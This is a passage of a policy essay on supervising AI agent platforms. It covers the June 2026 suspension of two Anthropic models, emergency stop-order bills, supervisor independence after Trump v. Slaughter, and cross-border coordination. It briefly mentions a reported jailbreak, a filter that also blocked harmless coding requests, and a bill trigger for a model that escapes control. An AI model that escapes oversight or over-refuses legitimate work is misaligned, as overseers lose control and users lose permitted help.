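Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

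The harm to users was probably modest, because the two models were three days old and Anthropic's other models kept running. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model were more exposed. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for hidden connections to the two models, including in suppliers' products, and to check whether their own rules required a review before switching to another model. These steps would have been much harder on a Friday night for a hospital whose agents had relied on one model for a year.

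The episode shows that the executive can act in an evening. But an order aimed at foreign users also cut off every American user, because the company could not stop the service for only some customers.

### Stop orders in law and in the bills

Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process for doing so. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) contains the most detailed process so far.

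| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, restriction or withdrawal of a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate, in practice after a breach or an alarming evaluation | The European Commission, through the AI Office | None fixed | A chance to respond first, except in urgent cases; then the EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | A hearing in the department; a court after a final order |
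| Export-control letter | A risk from foreign users or uses | The Commerce Department | None fixed | A licence application; a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Electricity order under section 202(c) | A shortage, a jump in demand or a similar emergency | The energy secretary | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental rules, renewable | A request to reconsider, then an appeals court |

Under FRONTIER, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was too close to allow one. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within another 30. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. But a court could suspend a provisional order only if the company claimed the law itself was unconstitutional, so a mistaken order could keep a model offline for more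 than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke one could go to prison.

The trigger is narrow. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, committed something like a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. The June jailbreak would not qualify if weaker public models could do the same, and a faulty purchasing update would not qualify no matter how many hospitals ran short.

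The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could then not repeat the June letter on that ground, but it could still cite another, such as use by a foreign army.

The secretary could limit the order to certain users or uses, such as stopping a model's cyber work while leaving hospital purchasing alone. But the secretary would have no duty to find out who relies on the model before stopping it. This is a serious omission, because an order against one developer would affect every platform that rents its model.

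SAFE would also let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR's licence could prevent an emergency if testers found the danger before release. Anthropic's draft would leave the final decision to a court, and the government would have to convince it that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That requirement would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would suit a threat that grows over weeks better than an attack in progress.

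The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that large developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that a shutdown could interrupt the businesses that use the model.

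The best arrangement for agent platforms is probably to let the supervisor act first, but only briefly. It could issue an order, with written reasons within a day, that expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. American judges already decide urgent requests for temporary orders within that time. A bad order would then restrict a company for three days instead of 45. The president or a minister would step in, under the same 72-hour limit, when an attack came from a foreign state or when several departments had to act together.

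### The faulty update, hour by hour

Suppose the purchasing platform in the scenario is under such a law, and the supervisor has a register of its customers.

- 6:00 a.m. The company installs the update for every customer at once.
- 7:30. A hospital buyer notices four orders for the same gloves and calls the platform's help line. A second hospital sees that its insulin order is missing and tells the health department.
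- 8:30. A bank finds that nobody has booked its cash delivery and tells its supervisor. The reports all name the same platform, so they reach the ecosystem supervisor's duty officer.
- 9:00. The officer calls the engineer listed in the register. The company has noticed only heavy traffic. The officer tells it to keep its logs and install nothing else.
- 9:20. The officer warns the suppliers' platforms that the surge may be false. Suppliers begin to hold any repeat order that arrives within an hour of the first, and freeze their prices.
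- 10:15. The company's engineers find the fault. They want to restore the old version, but it may not be able to read orders that the new version has written.
- 10:30. The officer orders the company to restore the old version in groups. Hospitals with less than a day's stock come first, and their staff place urgent orders by telephone in the meantime.
- Noon. The first hospitals are ordering normally again. Banks are booking cash by hand, and shops are still waiting.
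- 3:00 p.m. The last shops return to the old version. Staff start to sort the held orders into duplicates and real ones.

Several organizations could have isolated the platform sooner. The model's developer could have cut off the platform's access, the cloud provider could have shut down its servers, and each hospital could have disconnected. The suppliers were in the best position to intervene because they could hold the duplicate orders and still accept good ones.

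If the developer had cut the platform off at 9:00, correct orders would have stopped along with the duplicates, and the suppliers' agents might have cut production in response. Lorries might have waited at hospital gates because the same agents confirm deliveries. When the platform came back, thousands of agents would have found low stocks and ordered within the same few minutes, causing a second false surge.

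Some agents therefore have to keep working whatever else stops. Those that order urgent medicines come first, followed by those that keep payments and cash moving. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that advanced models have increased banks' fear of an outage that would keep them from sending money. Agents that restock shops' seasonal goods can wait.

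If an attacker had taken over the agents and was using the hospitals' logins, the opposite order would be right. The officer would have to cut the platform off at 9:00 and accept the harm, because every new purchase could be a theft. The hospitals would need another way to buy insulin within the hour.

The company could also fail financially. Suppose that two weeks later suppliers demand payment for the duplicate orders, a third of the customers have left, and the company can't pay its cloud bill. A court could appoint an administrator to keep the platform running for 60 days with public money while hospitals moved elsewhere. The owners would lose their investment first, and the administrator would repay the public from any sale before paying other creditors.

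### What has to be ready beforehand

Much of this response depends on work that the company and its customers must do before the update. Each hospital needs a continuity plan that lists its most urgent supplies, the staff who can order them and the suppliers' direct telephone numbers. The suppliers also need a plan for handling the rush of calls.

An agent needs credentials (logins and payment permissions) to act for a hospital. If only the platform holds them, a successor can't place orders, and an administrator who copies them to a new company creates a target for thieves. It is safer for the hospital to own its supplier accounts and lend the platform a permission that the hospital can cancel. If the platform fails, the hospital can cancel that permission and give a successor a new one within minutes.

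The successor also needs records of open orders, delivery addresses, spending limits and the hospital's standing instructions. The platform could send each customer a daily copy in a common format. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC had no prepared file of information to show bidders that weekend. In 2024 it began requiring large banks to be able to assemble one quickly. An agent platform could keep a similar file containing its software, the previous version and its contracts for models and cloud services. Those contracts should let an administrator keep the services for a fixed period at the normal price, and the platform could set aside enough cash to pay for the first month.

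A platform should also be able to stop one function, customer group or tool without stopping the rest. In June, Anthropic could not do this by users' nationality. If a company can only switch everything off, an official gains nothing by writing a narrower order.

Rehearsals would show which of these preparations work. A supervisor could disconnect a few volunteer hospitals from the platform on a quiet Sunday and measure how long they take to order insulin by telephone. It could then move their permissions and records to another platform and check whether the new agents place the right orders. The supervisor also needs to rehearse the restart, because agents that all come back at once can cause another failure.

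## Independence, accountability and funding

An official who can order an agent platform offline for 72 hours could use that power against a company the president dislikes, or decline to use it against a company that might later hire the official. People who fear political control want a supervisor that politicians can't dismiss, while those who fear capture by industry want one that doesn't depend on companies for money or staff. Others worry most about power without accountability. Skinner (2024), in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors can steer credit and shape markets, yet a tradition of independence meant for monetary policy has shielded them from political control.

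Guaranteed income from company fees makes a supervisor less vulnerable to pressure from the legislature, but it also gives the supervisor less reason to listen to legislators.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The law had long allowed a president to dismiss a member of the FTC only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 she lost by six votes to three.

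In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, that officials who use that power must answer to him, and that they do so only if he can remove them at will. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, when it decides cases against companies itself, and when it sues in federal court.

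A supervisor that ordered a platform to restore its old software would be using the same kind of power, so the president could almost certainly dismiss the supervisor's head. *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) says the ruling also ends this protection for the commissioners of FERC, the energy regulator that oversees NERC.

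The majority in *Slaughter* noted that the Federal Reserve might be different, and *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, confirmed this. The Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she contests her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of political interference. A president must have cause to remove a governor and must give notice and a hearing.

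Legislators might therefore want to put an AI supervisor inside the Fed, but the protection might not extend to it. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors have this protection, and supervising AI agents that buy supplies for a hospital has little to do with monetary policy. The move could also harm the Fed. Former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo, cited in Brookings' *Can the Federal Reserve be split in two*, thinks that presidential control over the Fed's regulation would inevitably threaten its independence on interest rates.

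The Court left Congress more freedom to create independent bodies that only investigate and inform. It said that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it distinguished the power to investigate from the power to sue. One example is GAO, the congressional auditor, whose head serves a 15-year term. A similar office could keep the register of dependencies and publish warnings, while an agency under the president designated companies and gave orders. A president could ignore a warning, but it would be public. This freedom may be limited, however. According to the National Law Review, the dissenting justices listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies the ruling might affect.

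The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect officials below an agency's head. Zachary Price, a law professor, argues in *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that it can, provided their superiors can control them in some other way, such as by reversing their decisions. He adds that having to overrule a subordinate makes interfering politically harder. A law for AI agents could apply this by letting a career engineer decide whether a platform has crossed the threshold for supervision, and letting the agency's head reverse the decision only in writing.

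### Auditors or elected control

Critics of a federal AI agency conclude that it can no longer be independent enough to trust. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, would give more of the daily work to private auditors under a federal overseer. An auditor could have a long contract that the government could end only through a formal process, whereas a president can dismiss an official by letter. Gadinis, who also prefers auditors, sees a warning in Trump's post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

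Wilf-Townsend's main evidence is the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. In February, after the company refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, a step the government normally reserves for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the move. In June, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Both episodes are good reasons to distrust unchecked discretion, but the orders came from departments whose heads presidents could already dismiss. An independent AI agency would not have prevented them unless Congress had also taken those powers away from the departments.

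MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, thinks the ruling changes little. Presidents already steered most commissions by choosing their chairs, and have long been able to fire the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency at will. Specialists still made most of the scientific decisions at those two agencies, by custom rather than law. He also asks whether voters want a president who can't carry out the policies they voted for. Roberts similarly argues that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and whom to fire.

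Elected officials have a strong claim to decide how much risk the public should accept for cheaper purchasing, but a weaker claim to decide whether an update is faulty, because that doesn't depend on who won the election. Legal protection of the supervisor's independence may not ensure a fair decision either. Price cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between federal agencies' legal protections and their reputations for independence.

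*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists other safeguards available to Congress: Senate confirmation, required procedures, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes that need support from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. This has already happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed three members. MacCarthy still favours a bipartisan commission for digital companies, but a president can leave the other party's seats empty. By June the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. A commission for AI agents would need to let one member sign a short emergency order.

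### Who pays

The budgets below cover very different jobs, and those marked "roughly" are approximate.

| Source of money | Who uses it | Amount | Who can squeeze it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual public budget | EU AI Office | Roughly €46 million for its launch; no current separate figure | The Commission, Parliament and member states |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Roughly £66 million a year in 2025 | The government and Parliament |
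| Levies on large financial firms | FSOC | $9.3 million for fiscal 2027 | Its own members, led by the Treasury secretary |
| | OFR | $62.0 million for fiscal 2027 | The Treasury |
| Membership fees and similar charges | FINRA | Roughly $1.5 billion a year | Its board; the SEC reviews its fees |
| | NERC | Roughly $120 million in 2025, mostly from electricity users through their utilities | Its board and FERC |
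| Hosting by a central bank | ESRB | Roughly €10 million a year in direct costs | The European Central Bank, which supplies staff and offices |

FSOC's budget, which Newsroom America gives as $9,337,069, pays for its Treasury office and its independent insurance member's office. The member agencies pay for everyone else who works on council business. FINRA needs a far larger budget because it examines thousands of brokerages and processes billions of market records a day. A supervisor of agent platforms would need a budget somewhere between the two. Employing 150 staff at an average cost of $300,000 would come to roughly $45 million a year, excluding computing costs.

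An annual budget gives legislators regular control over a supervisor, but it also lets them punish it for an unpopular decision. Funding the supervisor through levies avoids an annual budget vote. However, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) lost most of its staff even though it was funded by levies, because the Treasury decides how much of the money the office may spend.

Levies can also make a supervisor dependent on the companies that pay them. Before 2008, American banks could choose among supervisors by changing their charters, and the Office of Thrift Supervision got its revenue from fees on the firms it oversaw, with 12 to 15 percent coming from Washington Mutual. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office's supervision in 2007 because it wanted a more lenient supervisor. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress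 later abolished the office. A levy on agent platforms would be safer if platforms could not choose their supervisor and the law fixed the levy formula for several years.

A central bank can provide the supervisor with money and expert staff from the first day, but it will put its own concerns first. For example, an analyst on loan from the bank may notice a shortage of cash sooner than a shortage of insulin.

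Congress can also give an agency a standing source of money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requests its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law. A trade group for payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that Congress must appropriate public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending for stated purposes, so it doesn't have to be annual.

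Congress could fund an AI supervisor through the Federal Reserve, as it funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the protection this offers is limited. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the bureau's funding limit by almost half. A law could guard against the first problem by making the transfer automatic.

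### What happens when regulators are more independent

The broadest evidence comes from banking. Nicolò Fraccaroli, Rhiannon Sowerbutts and Andrew Whitworth (2020), in a Bank of England working paper, recorded reforms to regulators' independence in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019 and compared them with bank performance. After reforms that increased independence, banks had fewer bad loans, with no sign of lower profits or efficiency. The link may be partly coincidental, because governments often reform supervision after a crisis, when bad loans would tend to fall anyway.

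Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) had a cleaner comparison, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. They could therefore compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks in states with more lenient supervisors later failed more often. The leniency seemed to come partly from concern for the local economy and partly from a lack of resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. Distance from local interests apparently helped federal supervisors to be stricter, although they were not free of politics.

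Research on regulatory staff who move to industry has produced mixed results. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to demonstrate their skills, though those based in Washington showed some signs of favouring industry. By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners approved patents at a rate more than a tenth higher for firms that later hired them.

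The difference may arise because trial lawyers impress future employers by winning cases, while patent examiners can please them by approving their applications. Staff who decide whether an agent platform has passed its tests are more like patent examiners, so the risk of capture is probably higher among them than among the lawyers who prosecute violations.

Paying auditors differently can also change what they report. Wilf-Townsend cites a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment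 changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But it is a strong argument against letting AI companies choose their own auditors, and a similar pool could pay for auditors of agent platforms.

### Engineers who can afford to stay

A supervisor with no conflicts of interest can still depend on the industry if nobody on its staff can read an agent's logs, because it will have to accept the company's explanation of a failure. The ordinary US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI developers pay experienced engineers several times that. Some financial regulators, including the SEC and the FDIC, are allowed to set their own higher pay scales, and an AI supervisor would need the same freedom.

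Bans on moving to industry also have drawbacks. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a rule that limits former federal employees' contacts with their old agency if their salary exceeded a threshold. Many salaries clustered just below it. In agencies with broad powers and close contact with well-paid industries, about 32 percent of regulators appeared to give up around 5 percent of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. They evidently valued their future jobs, and their agencies issued fewer and less costly rules.

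A long ban without better pay might therefore keep good engineers from applying. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, and stable careers with conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step toward a job at an AI company. They would also let companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools. That seems reasonable if the borrowed engineers never evaluate their own employer, but the supervisor would need enough permanent staff to check the tools.

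### Keeping a powerful supervisor honest

Each of the usual ways to hold a supervisor to account can get in the way of keeping secrets or acting quickly.

| Tool | What it can reveal or correct | Conflict with secrecy | Conflict with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Different treatment of similar companies | Details may help attackers | Small if full reasons follow the order |
| Legislative hearings | Neglect, favouritism and waste | Closed sessions leave the public out | Small, since they come afterwards |
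| Judicial review | Orders without evidence or legal authority | The company may need to see classified evidence | Serious if a judge must approve an order first |
| Outside evaluation | Warnings and patterns missed over years | Evaluators need full access and security clearance | None, but too slow to correct an urgent order |
| Sunset clause | Powers that are no longer justified | Little | None at first, but a power may lapse when someone needs it |

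Published reasons would have mattered most in the dispute over Fable 5. As Wilf-Townsend points out, the public had to choose between evidence the government didn't disclose and a rebuttal from a company with an interest in the outcome. A supervisor could name the platform and the type of danger at once, give the company the technical evidence within a day, and publish the rest after engineers fix the fault. If some evidence had to stay secret, a judge could examine it with a security-cleared lawyer acting for the company. The lawyer could not discuss it freely with the company, so a false claim about the software might still go unnoticed.

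Outside evaluators could look for problems that show up only across many cases. GAO could compare how the supervisor treated companies that had supported the president with how it treated those that hadn't. It could also check how often employees left for companies that had received favourable decisions. With only a few large platforms, these comparisons could at best suggest a problem.

Sunset clauses have become more valuable since *Slaughter*. In his concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch warns that Congress can give power to an agency by a simple majority but may need a veto-proof majority to take it back, because a president has every reason to keep a power he now controls. With a sunset clause, the power ends unless both houses vote to renew it, so a president who wants to keep it has to persuade them.

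An expiry date can also end a useful power merely because legislators are busy or divided. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the programme under which federal inspectors checked security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites, and the inspections stopped. For AI agents, the emergency powers could expire after five years while the register and the duty to report incidents continued. If Congress missed the deadline, the supervisor could still tell hospitals which platform had failed, but it could no longer order the company to fix it.

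## Supervising agent platforms across borders

A supervisor can normally give orders and send inspectors only within its own country, so people disagree about who should supervise a platform that serves several countries. Some argue that national supervisors can coordinate informally, because officials can start making phone calls and simple agreements at once and adapt them to each case. Supporters of a standing international board reply that officials who have never worked together won't learn how during an emergency. Others want each country to supervise every platform that serves its users, arguing that no foreign authority will put another country's hospitals first.

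Bank supervisors have tried versions of all these approaches since 1974. Their experience applies to agent platforms, with one major difference. A platform can serve a hospital abroad over the internet without anyone's permission, whereas a foreign bank normally needs a licence before it can take deposits.

### A board that cannot give orders

The G20 group of large economies founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to coordinate financial authorities after the financial crisis. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, its plenary has 59 representatives of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, and 14 representatives of international bodies such as the IMF. The plenary decides by consensus. A secretariat in Basel supports it with 40 staff, most of them on loan from member authorities.

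Members of the Financial Stability Board promise to adopt international standards and to let other members review how well they have done so. But the Board's charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) creates no legal rights or obligations, and under its *Articles of Association* (2013), members can opt out of any decision that conflicts with their own laws or policies.

The board's most effective tool is its annual list, published since 2011, of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. It chooses them using a scoring method from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The 2025 list named 29 banks, and national authorities require each of them to hold extra capital (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list*, 2025). The 2026 list, published on 25 November, includes five Chinese banks (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned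 Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). An international body can therefore designate companies effectively without power over them, provided that national laws attach duties to the list.

The same method worked less well outside banking. The FSB published a list of insurers in 2013, suspended it in 2020 and abandoned it in 2022. A similar plan for other financial companies never got past consultation. Unlike banks, agent platforms have no national supervisors who could act on such a list.

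### How much members carry out

The best evidence on compliance is the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), which former board chair Randal Quarles led at the G20's request. It found that members complied most with the reforms they agreed soon after the 2008 crisis. For example, all the main home and host countries except Brazil now require the listed banks to keep enough capital and long-term debt to absorb losses if they fail.

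Members have been worse at keeping later promises. They were due to adopt the last part of the Basel III capital rules by January 2023. As of October 2025, Britain planned to start in 2027 and the United States had no date. By the review's estimate, Basel III will take nearly 20 years from its beginnings to full adoption. The review also found weaknesses in the monitoring, much of which relies on self-reporting by members. The FSB published a method in 2016 for assessing countries' rules on failing banks, but nobody had completed an assessment with it.

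Crypto-assets are a closer comparison with AI agents because the technology changes quickly and companies can easily serve customers from abroad. The Financial Stability Board's *Implementation Monitoring* reports significant gaps in how countries apply the Board's crypto recommendations, which let companies choose the most lenient country. Agent platforms could do the same.

A board without legal force seems to work best when its members have just suffered the same disaster. AI agents haven't caused one on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, so a new board would have to ask for costly rules without that pressure.

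### From Herstatt to BCCI

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank with large losses on currency trades. The German business day had ended, but it was still morning in New York, and banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks never received the dollars it owed them. The German authorities had followed their own law and working hours, but much of the loss fell abroad.

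The central bank governors of the leading economies set up the Basel Committee later that year. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* describes one of the Committee's first aims as ensuring that no bank escaped supervision. The Committee's 1975 agreement, known as the Concordat, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between the home authority, where the bank is based, and the host authority, where it also operates. Broadly, the host authority checked that a local office could pay its bills, and the home authority checked that the bank as a whole was solvent. The Concordat was only guidance. A 1983 revision put more weight on the home authority's view of the whole group.

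The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had no home authority with a view of the whole group. It operated in 69 countries through a holding company in Luxembourg, whose law did not subject holding companies to supervision, and ran its main banks from Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. In 1988, supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a college, a standing group to coordinate their work on BCCI, which other authorities later joined. The college did not stop the fraud. Supervisors in several countries seized BCCI on 5 July 1991, after auditors had given the Bank of England evidence of massive fraud.

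American depositors lost little, because the Federal Reserve had never let BCCI take deposits from the public. This supports the view that each host should protect its own users. But BCCI had secretly acquired shares in First American, an American banking group whose buyers had assured the Fed that BCCI wasn't involved. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, by Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor, reports that when the Fed later asked for help abroad, Luxembourg's regulator had trouble getting the information and the Cayman regulator said it had no relevant records. The three were Fed officials defending their record before Congress, but the episode still shows that a careful host can miss what a company hides in another country.

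Both the United States and the Basel Committee responded by making access depend on home supervision. A 1991 American law required a foreign bank that wanted to enter the country to have comprehensive supervision of its worldwide business at home, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1992) told banks. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules:

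1. A capable home authority should supervise the whole banking group.
2. Both the home and the host authority must consent before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. Home authorities must be able to collect information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. If the host finds that any of these conditions is missing, it can keep the bank out, or admit it with restrictions and supervise the local business itself.

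The committee set no minimum standard for sharing information between authorities, leaving this to be settled case by case. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the rules brought no significant improvement because they were hard to apply and left gaps. This seems too harsh in one respect, since the fourth rule gave hosts a sound reason to turn away a bank like BCCI.

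### Colleges, crisis groups and Credit Suisse

After 2008, supervisors set up colleges for all the largest international banks. They also created crisis management groups, in which the home authority and the main host authorities plan together for a bank's failure. By 2023, most of these banks had such a group and a written cooperation agreement. Cooperation went further in the EU. Alford's *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* traces how voluntary cooperation became binding law over about fifty years, in response to bank failures, and led to a single supervisor within the European Central Bank.

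Supervisory colleges don't remove conflicts of interest between home and host supervisors. A branch can be a minor part of a bank's business but essential to a small host country. The Vienna Initiative, a forum for authorities and banks with business in central and eastern Europe, points out that home and host supervisors have different responsibilities and that some hosts have no seat in the college.

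Credit Suisse was the first large test of a cross-border plan. Swiss authorities planned to turn some of the bank's debt into shares, so that investors would bear the losses while the bank stayed open. American and British authorities had spent months preparing with them. But on 19 March 2023, the Swiss government instead used emergency law to arrange a sale to UBS, with a public guarantee and large central bank loans.

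The authorities therefore did not follow the plan, although it gave them an alternative if the sale fell through. According to Quarles's review, planning and cooperation between countries limited the damage, but the FSB called for more work on making such plans usable. The FSB was judging its own framework, so its praise deserves some caution. Even so, officials in three countries already knew the bank and one another that weekend because of the preparation.

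Host authorities for an agent platform should expect something similar. A supervisory college could give them early warning and people to call, but the home government would probably choose whichever solution it preferred at the time. Each host would still need its own way to keep hospitals supplied.

### One platform, three jurisdictions and a data centre

Suppose the purchasing company in the scenario is based in the United States, has customers in the EU and Britain as well, and runs its agents on servers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The United States is the home country, and the EU countries and Britain are hosts. The UAE has no users to protect, but it can inspect the servers or cut them off, so a college for agent platforms would need to include countries that host only the servers.

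| Authority | What it would share | What it might want in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| US supervisor (home) | Update schedule, test results, engineers' contacts, number of customers in each country | American customers back first; no publicity about security flaws |
| EU national authorities (hosts) | Incident reports, hospitals that are short of medicines | Their own hospitals back first; access to the company's logs |
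| UK authority (host) | The same, with help from AISI's engineers | Equal treatment despite having fewer customers |
| UAE authority (computing) | Outages and other trouble at the data centre | To keep the business and avoid foreign inspectors |

None of the first three has a body responsible for agent platforms today, so by the standard of the 1992 rules, the European hosts could conclude that the platform lacks a capable home supervisor. Shutting it out would leave their own hospitals without a purchasing system, so they would more likely admit it with conditions. They could require it to keep the old software ready and to set up a local subsidiary that they can fine. The EU's DORA already requires foreign technology suppliers that it classes as critical to finance to set up an EU subsidiary.

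A college would be useful within the first hour. The time difference made the losses worse in 1974, but here it could help. When the faulty update goes out at 6:00 a.m. in New York, it is 11:00 a.m. in London and noon in Paris, so European buyers are at work and could see duplicate orders before most American buyers reach their desks. If European authorities shared a duty line with the American supervisor, the supervisor could call the company by 7:00 a.m. New York time instead of 9:00.

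The hardest dispute would be over whom to reconnect first. The college could agree in advance that hospitals with less than a day's stock come first, wherever they are. It would also have to decide which host countries get a seat, and dependence on the platform is a better test than revenue. If Ireland provided 2 percent of the company's revenue but most Irish hospitals used the platform, a college made up of the company's largest markets would leave out one of the countries most at risk.

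Sometimes the home government will cause the interruption. The Commerce Department's June letter on Fable 5 restricted foreign users in particular, and the model went offline everywhere. A college agreement could require the home authority to warn hosts before such an order. A government that believed it was stopping an attack might fail to give the warning, but hosts could at least ask for an explanation afterwards.

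Each host could receive the list of its own hospitals and only totals for other countries. Another of the 1992 rules would also suit platforms well. Under it, an authority that stays silent about how duties are divided is treated as having accepted its share.

If each host supervised the company independently, the company might have to run separate software for each market. That would cost more, but a bad update in one market might not reach the others. Quarles's review makes a similar point about finance, where some kinds of fragmentation can reduce the spread of shocks between countries. Separate versions would not help if they all depended on the same model.

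### A stability board or a certificate

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). With support from national regulators, it would assess weaknesses, pool expertise and respond to AI crises. Unlike the FSB, it would deal directly with technology companies, and it could remove a dangerous open model from the internet or direct national authorities to do so. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposes the board alongside a scientific panel and an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China.

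A direct line to companies would save time in an emergency. But a power to direct national authorities goes far beyond any power members have given the FSB. The article would also let states keep a final veto over policy, which a government could use when the board most needed to act. Suleyman was running an AI company when he wrote the article, which gives companies a large role but also warns against regulatory capture.

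Bremmer and Suleyman think AI governance must have no gaps, because a single uncontrolled model could do harm anywhere. The requirement is less strict for agent platforms. Harm from a purchasing platform, for example, falls mostly on the countries where it has customers and suppliers, so a board with only some governments could still prevent a good deal of it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, that meet minimum standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop exporting specialised chips to them. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate, whereas FSB members can ignore one another's delays without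 penalty.

Aviation, one of their models, shows that this kind of pressure can work. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's safety rating in September 2023, after Mexico had strengthened its aviation law.

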